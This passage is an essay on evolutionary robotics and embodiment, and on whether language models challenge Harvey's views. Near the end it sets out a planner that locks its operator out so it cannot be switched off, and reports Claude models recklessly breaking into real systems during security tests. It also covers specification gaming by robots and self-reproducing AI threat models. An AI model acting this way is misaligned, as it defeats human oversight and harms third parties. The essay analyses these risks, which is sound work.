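Evolving on real hardware is slow, but a simulation gives selection many more chances to exploit mistakes in the model. Brooks had warned that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether adding the right amount of noise to the simulation would help. They modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and set the model's constants from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors.

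They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise, five with as much as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice as much. Each run started with 64 random controllers and made 1,000 evaluations, which took 40 minutes to an hour. They then loaded the evolved controllers into a real Khepera and gave each two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real behaviour matched. The averages were:

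| Task and noise in simulation | Quality of behaviour | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacles, as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacles, double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Lamp, none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lamp, as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Lamp, double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The group with realistic noise scored best on both marks in both tasks. Each group had five runs and the experimenters gave the marks by eye, so the small differences mean little, but two of the failures show why the noise matters. One noise-free controller circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and hit obstacles because it couldn't sense anything on one side. A controller from the double-noise group had crossed wiring like the light-seeking vehicle's, but its two sensors were barely lit when it faced the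 lamp. In simulation, random jolts often pushed both readings high enough to drive it forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered almost on the spot.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple interactions, but expected it to become less practical as these grew more complex. Jakobi later extended the idea by modelling only the features that a behaviour had to depend on and varying everything else at random, so that evolved controllers could not rely on it. Controllers he evolved this way found the triangle when run on the real overhead robot. Accuracy therefore matters less than keeping controllers from relying on the simulation's errors.

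### A circuit that used its own chip

Adrian Thompson, another member of the Sussex group, took the opposite course and let evolution exploit the hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. A string of 1,800 bits configured a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's cells. The circuit had to give one steady output for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. It had no clock, and its gates switched in billionths of a second, while one cycle of each tone lasted a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second, respectively.

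According to McDaniel's slides, also titled *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, the apparatus played ten half-second tones in each test, five of each kind, in random order. Each new string had 2.7 mutations on average. After several thousand generations, a circuit could tell the tones apart. Some of its cells had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) also describes parts that looked unnecessary but turned out to be essential. These parts presumably affected their neighbours through the chip's physics, which a circuit diagram leaves out.

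Of the Sussex results, Thompson's circuit comes closest to the evidence Harvey needed to justify using evolution. The triangle robot turned out to have a simple explanation, and an engineer could have designed something equivalent, but nobody could have derived Thompson's circuit from the rules of digital design, because it broke them. However, the circuit worked less well in another part of the chip or at a different temperature. Engineers give up efficiency so that a design will work on every copy of a chip, and Thompson's fitness function did not include that requirement.

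### Learning without changing connections

By 2005 the group was presenting evolution chiefly as a way of doing science. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, recommended it for building small, complete models of cognition with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices". The first of their three examples was Ezequiel Di Paolo's simulated robots, which approached lights and whose networks changed their own connections whenever a node became too active or not active enough. After evolution Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, which is like uncrossing the wires of the light-seeking vehicle. The robots moved away from the light at first, but some eventually approached it again, although they had never been tested with swapped sensors during evolution.

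In the second example, on the origins of learning, Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Harvey evolved robots that had to find a target with the help of a lamp. The lamp was near the target in some worlds and at the opposite end in others, so a robot had to find out which kind of world it was in and use this on later trials. Its connection strengths were fixed for life, and it received no separate reward signal. The robots that evolved to do this held the information in the activity of their nodes, as the self-connected node does. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) cites this work as a challenge to the usual view of learning, because the networks' responses depended on their history even though their connections did not change. The third study was about how an agent comes to synchronize with an outside rhythm during its lifetime.

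Results like these are existence proofs. A single robot that learns without changes in connection strengths disproves the claim that learning requires them. It doesn't show how animals learn. Physiologists have measured connections changing as sea slugs learn, and an evolved robot is not evidence against those measurements. The models also reflected the experimenters' prejudices, since the experimenters chose the sensors, the kind of node, the world and the fitness function. The advantage of the models is that these choices are written down, so other experimenters can change them.

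### Why Harvey denied that evolution is optimisation

Harvey objected to the word "optimisation" because he meant to keep adapting evolved controllers to new tasks, as in the steps from wide target to triangle. *Seeing the Light* treats evolution as exploration from where the population already is. This is also why the experiments used copies of one ancestor. Mixing the genes of two unrelated working controllers usually gives one that doesn't work, while close relatives can exchange genes more safely.

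Harvey used neutral networks to explain how a population of near-copies can avoid getting stuck. He described them on his old web page as "pathways of neutral mutations through sequence space". A neutral mutation leaves fitness unchanged, and a neutral network is a set of strings connected by such mutations. Suppose a controller has four bits, and the first switches a component on. While the component is off, the other three bits do nothing and the score is 5. When it is on, 1111 scores 9 and every other setting scores 2. From 0000, switching the component on gives 1000, which scores 2, and no other single mutation changes the score. A method that accepts only improvements stops there. But a population can drift from 0000 through 0100 and 0110 to 0111 without losing fitness, and one more mutation then gives 1111, which scores 9.

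Harvey and Thompson reported in 1996 that the population in the tone experiment consisted of close relatives but still moved a long way through the space of possible strings. They suggested that neutral networks might be crucial to how well evolution works. How much drift helps depends on the problem. In the example, one switched-off string in eight is next to the good solution, but if the component had 20 settings and only one combination worked, the proportion would be about one in a million. Someone who runs a genetic algorithm on one fixed fitness function can fairly call it optimisation, since many optimisation methods accept changes that bring no gain. Harvey's distinction matters most when the task keeps changing.

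### Small tasks and opaque controllers

Harvey and his colleagues had argued that robots should be evolved because complex ones would be too hard for people to design, but the robots they evolved approached paper shapes and lamps. A competent engineer could have programmed most of these behaviours in an afternoon. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff, who had worked on the triangle robot, asked in 1996 whether evolving a controller took less effort than designing one. The Sussex experiments could not settle this question, because none of them compared evolution with hand design on a task that was hard for both.

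Harvey (2009), in *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*, gave a reason to expect trouble with larger tasks. He estimated that evolution gains at most roughly one bit of useful information per generation, "with lots of small print". If selection keeps the better half of a population, each generation gains about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 35 numbers of a five-node network, at eight bits each, take up 280 bits. If every bit mattered, the overhead robot would need at least 280 generations, or more than two weeks of continuous running. A network with a million connections would need eight million generations, whereas gradient-based training can correct every connection at once. The final 15 generations of the triangle experiment would likewise have added at most about 15 bits, so controllers that could do the task must have been fairly common among networks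 similar to those already in the population.

Evolved controllers are also hard to understand. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, noted that internal representations are difficult to identify in even very simple evolved vision systems. Harvey replied that a machine has to be opaque if we are to call it creative or free. We apply those words to behaviour, and he thought we would withhold them from a machine if we could see it following rules. Anyone who wants to build such a machine therefore needs a method that, like natural selection, works without an understanding of the mechanism. He also doubted that full understanding was possible. People only partly understand the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, and he thought it as absurd to expect a human brain to understand a brain with 100 billion neurons as to expect the worm to understand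 its own.

The comparison with the worm is weaker than it sounds, because people, unlike worms, divide up work, write down results and build instruments, and together they regularly understand things that none of them could hold in mind alone. The reply also fits badly with the programme of 2005. An evolved robot can be a counterexample to a general claim even if nobody knows how it works, but to learn from it how learning or perception might be done, somebody has to analyse it, as the group did with the triangle robot. Opacity is also a practical problem, since the controllers that failed after dark had passed all their tests during the day.

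Evolutionary robotics is still active, and recent work often combines evolution with learning and evolves the body as well as the controller. *Efficient and Diverse Generative Robot Designs using Evolution and Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards, as ways to generate robot designs. Its method scores robots on how well they explore while their bodies evolve, then tests them on particular tasks. In *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, Hahm (2025) tested continuous-time networks and other controllers in wheeled, jointed and soft bodies, with and without a rule that changes connections during the robot's life. Van Diggelen's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Robots Need Some Education*, is about the complexity of learning in evolved robots.

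## Whether AI without a body or evolution refutes Harvey

While some researchers were evolving robots that could approach paper shapes, others were building systems with no body and no evolutionary history that would later do far more. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this an enormous number of times. Such models now write software on request, prove difficult theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Neither classical AI nor artificial life produced anything with that range. If intelligent behaviour requires a body and an evolutionary history, language models should not be capable of it.

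ARC-AGI-3 roughly tests the objection that AI models only recombine what people have written and would be lost in a new place where they had to act to find anything out. The player gets a small game without instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by trying moves and watching what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The low scores in March were therefore not proof that exploration needs a physical body.

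Models do worse at open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This is a real limit, but it gives Harvey little support, because inexperienced human researchers make the same mistakes despite having bodies. A simpler explanation is that training works best where a computer can check the answer.

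### Deep learning and cybernetics

Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, claimed much of this success for his own side. He divided a century of technical approaches to AI into two camps, the "GOFAIstic" (from "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for classical AI) and the cybernetic. Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and Harvey grouped artificial life with it. He credited the cybernetic camp with making deep learning possible. Deep learning is the training of many-layered networks, and language models depend on it.

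In 1948 the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, one of the best-known cybernetic machines. It had four units, each with a needle whose position affected the other three. If a needle moved out of its safe range, a switch repeatedly changed that unit's connections at random until the needles settled. Ashby did not work out the right connections beforehand. Harvey's publications include a commentary called *Standing on the broad shoulders of Ashby* and a short paper on reproducing the homeostat's switch as a dynamical system. Deep learning also adjusts connections until behaviour is acceptable, but it calculates the adjustments instead of making them at random.

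Harvey also influenced Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In the University of Sussex obituary, Hinton recalled that the teenage Harvey told him a memory might be spread over many brain cells, each of which helped to store many memories. "That idea drove my research for the next 60 years," he said. The Gradient's *An Introduction to Artificial Life for People Who Like AI* also lists Hinton among the deep learning pioneers whom Harvey influenced.

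For example, suppose a unit with two connections multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 1, then adds the results. The inputs (1, 1) give 3 and the inputs (1, −1) give 1. Each answer depends on both connections, so neither connection holds a memory on its own. If damage reduces the second connection from 1 to 0.8, the answers become 2.8 and 1.2, so both memories get slightly worse but neither disappears. In 1996 Harvey and Jim Stone reported a stranger consequence of shared storage. When a network had partly forgotten one set of associations, training it on an unrelated set usually improved its recall of the first.

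The success of such networks counts against the classical programme of writing knowledge down as symbols and rules. A language model does run on an ordinary computer, which fits Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system, but the symbols its programmers wrote describe arithmetic on connection strengths, not blocks, tables or journeys. Harvey's claim to credit for this success is weaker than his claim that the networks descend from cybernetics. Deep learning kept the cybernetic network but dropped the continuous timing, the body and usually the evolution, which he had spent his career defending.

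### An agent's concerns and its designer's

Harvey thought the distinction between tools and agents mattered more than the one between techniques. A tool has no agency or motivation of its own. In the 2024 paper he argued that researchers, whichever technique they used, had mostly framed their problems in the classical way, as making tools for people to use. He had already drawn this contrast in the title of a 2020 conference paper, *What Matters? Agent Concerns, Agent-designer Concerns*.

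A flat battery in a smoke alarm matters to the people asleep upstairs, but nothing matters to the alarm. A bacterium swimming toward sugar, by contrast, will starve if it goes the wrong way, whether or not anyone is watching. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) similarly argues that AI research as a whole measures intelligence by tasks that have no relevance for the agent, so the results reveal more about the designers' intelligence than the agent's. Sims proposed looking instead for "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about conditions compatible with its own continued existence.

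Mortality also bears on this question, and Harvey put the word in the titles of both his 2024 papers on AI risk. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) develops one version of the connection. It uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's contrast between animals, whose nervous systems survival has shaped, and language models, which are "spirits" trained on internet text. A zebra, for example, can run minutes after birth. When a model "dies" in training, an episode ends and the model starts again. The paper concludes that an agent with endless lives has nothing at stake when it calculates.

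Part of its evidence is the mathematics of reinforcement learning. An agent usually multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and every step brings a reward of 1, the total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. *The Metaphysics We Train* objects that γ is meant to keep this sum finite, not to model death. But suppose the agent counts future rewards in full and has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed after each step. Its chance of surviving *t* steps is 0.99ᵗ, so its expected total is also 100, and the same behaviour is best in both cases. The equation therefore cannot show whether an agent has anything at stake.

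A better argument for the importance of mortality is that living things have to work to stay alive. A bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in energy and repairing its membrane. People may delete a language model that performs poorly, but otherwise its file stays on the disk without the model doing anything.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, observed that even researchers who want agents to set their own goals usually write the motivation in by hand, for example by rewarding novelty. They proposed starting from the need to avoid death and letting other motivations emerge from it, which would put artificial agents in a situation closer to the bacterium's. In a simple version, the agent has an energy level that should stay near 10, and its reward is the reduction in its distance from that level. At level 4, a meal worth 3 units brings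 it to 7 and gives a reward of 3. At level 10, the same meal takes it to 13 and gives a reward of −3. The value of food therefore depends on the agent's condition. But a programmer still chose the number 10 and wrote the rule that makes a shortage bad, so the objection to designed motivations applies here too.

This argument applies at least as strongly to the Sussex robots. Their fitness function specified precisely what the experimenters wanted. A robot that wrongly drove to the rectangle did not run short of energy, and its trial lasted as long as any other. Afterwards a computer made fewer copies of its controller, which the controller could neither detect nor prevent. If a concern has to be about something that affects the agent's own survival, these robots had none, although they had evolved. Tom Ray's Tierra comes closer to meeting this condition because its programs received no score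 for good behaviour, but Ray still supplied the copying instructions and the routine that removed old programs.

*What am I for?* (Taylor, 2020) discusses the same problem through Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". Harvey also wrote a chapter on the play. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers, and one of the managers says they have no will of their own. By the final scene, two of them have begun to care for each other, and one asks what she is for. The robots cannot reproduce, and Taylor's subtitle pairs self-purpose with self-reproduction. If robots could reproduce, selection could act on them without an experimenter scoring them. But reproduction cannot be a requirement for each individual, because a mule cannot reproduce and plainly has concerns.

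Some researchers reject the demand that an agent's goals come from the agent. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) argues that simple organisms which follow fixed rules face the same objection as computer programs, since an observer could be supplying all the meaning in their behaviour. Yet meaning for the organism itself emerged as evolution continued, so it might also emerge in artificial systems. An outside origin, whether in natural selection or in a programmer's reward, does not by itself make a concern somebody else's. Hunger, for example, comes from natural selection and nobody chooses to feel it, but a hungry person's wish for food is still her own.

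Harvey's position also has an internal difficulty. His 2005 chapter treated goals as part of an observer's description of behaviour, so an observer can also describe a language model as trying to fix a program. To deny that the model has motivations, Harvey needed a stricter standard, such as the bacterium's need to keep itself alive. That standard is defensible, but the light-seeking vehicle and the robots he evolved don't meet it either.

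### Whether the body must be physical

Simon McGregor, who had written a paper with Harvey in 2005, asked in a 2023 title *Is ChatGPT Really Disembodied?* The answer depends on which part of embodiment matters. A chatbot has no body if the important part is weight, friction and springy legs, but many current systems have one if it is a loop in which each action changes what the agent senses next. A language model that works as a programmer runs a test, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the test again. Like the triangle robot, which did not have to identify the shape before it moved, the model gets the missing information by acting and need not work out the whole fault in advance.

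Shawn Beaulieu and Sam Kriegman went further in *Glamour muscles* (2023). They saw no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space, such as language. They considered having a body, or moving it, a trivial sort of embodiment. To them, what mattered was that living things continually resist destruction and rework how their bodies are built and what those bodies are for. By this standard, a program that cannot move through physical space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. Living things also act in other kinds of space. A cell that corrects its internal chemistry moves through a range of possible concentrations without going anywhere, and a salamander that regrows a leg corrects errors in its shape.

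This view saves the principle of embodiment but makes it much less useful as an objection to language models. It also leaves out timing, which Harvey insisted on. The games in ARC-AGI-3 and most programming tools wait for the next move, but a robot that is about to fall over has to act immediately. So the ARC scores are good evidence that a system without a physical body can learn about an unfamiliar world by acting in it, but they are not evidence about the kind of control that Harvey's dynamical networks were for.

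Robotics provides a more direct test. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on pictures and text from the web and on recordings of robots at work. In situations that the robot recordings did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1, which had no web training. Knowledge that the model acquired without a body therefore made a robot more competent. Brooks argued from natural history that movement comes first and abstract knowledge afterwards, but RT-2 shows that engineers can usefully work in the other order. However, the web material alone did not teach the robot how to move its arm. For that, Google needed about 130,000 recordings, which it collected with 13 robots over 17 months.

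### Evolution against learning

Harvey and Hinton had a long argument about how to set a network's connection strengths. According to Hinton, Harvey became interested in AI again in 1986 and thought reinforcement learning "a better bet than backpropagation". Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, and gradient descent uses the result.

Suppose a network has one connection of strength *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*. If the input is 2 and *w* is 0.5, the output is 1. If the correct output is 3 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is ½ × 2² = 2. Backpropagation calculates that the error changes with *w* at a rate of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so *w* should increase. Increasing *w* by one-tenth of the size of that rate makes it 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 0.72. A reinforcement learner whose score is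 the negative of the error would receive only the number −2. It could try *w* = 0.6, find that the score rises to −1.62 and keep the change. The difference between the two methods is small with one connection, but with a billion, backpropagation gives a separate correction for every connection, while the reward is still a single number.

Backpropagation gets this advantage by using more information. In its basic form it needs the correct output, and nobody can say what voltage each motor should receive at every instant as a robot crosses a room. An experimenter can usually say only whether the robot arrived, so rewards and artificial evolution were sensible choices for Harvey's problems. Text suits backpropagation unusually well because every next word is a correct answer that someone has already written.

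Later developments have supported Hinton on how to begin training and partly supported Harvey on how to continue it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then commonly use rewards to improve its behaviour. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model with rewards for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. DeepSeek still used backpropagation, because the two methods that Harvey and Hinton argued about do different jobs. The rewards determined which answers should become more likely, and backpropagation calculated how to change the model's connections to make them so.

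Artificial evolution can do some of this later work too. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues improved language models with billions of connections by adding random changes to all of them, scoring the results and moving toward the changes that scored well. They used only 30 variants at a time and no backpropagation. By Harvey's estimate of about one bit per generation, evolution could not feasibly set billions of numbers from scratch. But here it started with a trained network, and a great many small changes to that network must have been useful. This resembles Harvey's advice to adapt something that already works, except that backpropagation had produced the starting network.

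Language models also depend indirectly on natural evolution, because people with evolved bodies wrote the text that trains them. The word "heavy" is useful partly because the people who write it have lifted things. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as intelligence made from nothing. It doesn't show that each intelligent agent needs its own body or lineage, because the model gets the benefits of both without having either.

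### Acting without a stake

Harvey drew a reassuring conclusion about existential risk, the danger that machines might take control from humanity or destroy it. He argued that because AI tools lack motivation, the risks could be blamed entirely on human users, and that the robots "could not care less".

Several other writers start from the same contrast between organisms and tools. Jaeger (2023) thinks true agency in artificial systems is extremely unlikely and wants debate to focus on the dangers and opportunities of existing narrow AI. *Instrumental succession* says much speculation about AI comes from assuming that advanced systems will behave like organisms, although natural selection shaped human goals to serve reproduction, whereas engineers made the machines. *Moral zombies* criticises the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicted in 2008 that AI systems would develop "basic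 drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. It argues that "drive" is only a manner of speaking, because an algorithm does not feel drawn to anything.

Omohundro's prediction doesn't need the feeling. Consider the planner STRIPS, which looks for any chain of actions that leads to its goal. Suppose its goal is to deliver a parcel, its list of facts includes "the operator will switch the robot off at noon", and one available action is to lock the operator out. If delivery takes until one o'clock, the chain that works includes locking the door. STRIPS selects that action because the parcel will not arrive otherwise and nobody specified that the operator must be able to get in. It does so without fearing being switched off or having anything to lose.

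Recent incidents show how a system can go wrong by pursuing its task. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

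This account doesn't require the models to have a wish to survive or any concerns of their own, so it is compatible with Harvey's view of motivation. It fits less well with blaming users alone. People made the configuration error and trained the models, but the testers had asked for attacks on simulated targets, and the models continued after they had evidence that the targets were real. Even though people are responsible, engineers still have to study the models and change how they respond to such evidence, as well as check the network settings, to prevent this from happening again.

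Harvey's laboratory had seen a harmless version of the problem when evolved robots chased reflections along the walls. Selection had rewarded a response to brightness, which matched what the experimenters wanted only under some conditions, so the robots went wrong without any desire to thwart anyone. A more capable system can find many more ways to meet the literal terms of its task without doing what was intended, and can do more damage as a result.

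In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini accepts that present systems pursue goals that others assign to them, but he sees a greater danger in digital systems that gather energy to maintain and reproduce themselves. He argues that this biological-style agency could emerge without high intelligence. A computer virus that could change its code and pay for its own computing time would be a step in that direction. Harvey's argument gives no reassurance about a system with this kind of agency, because it would have something to lose. His reassurance depends on AI having no concerns of its own, and some artificial life researchers want to build agents that have them.
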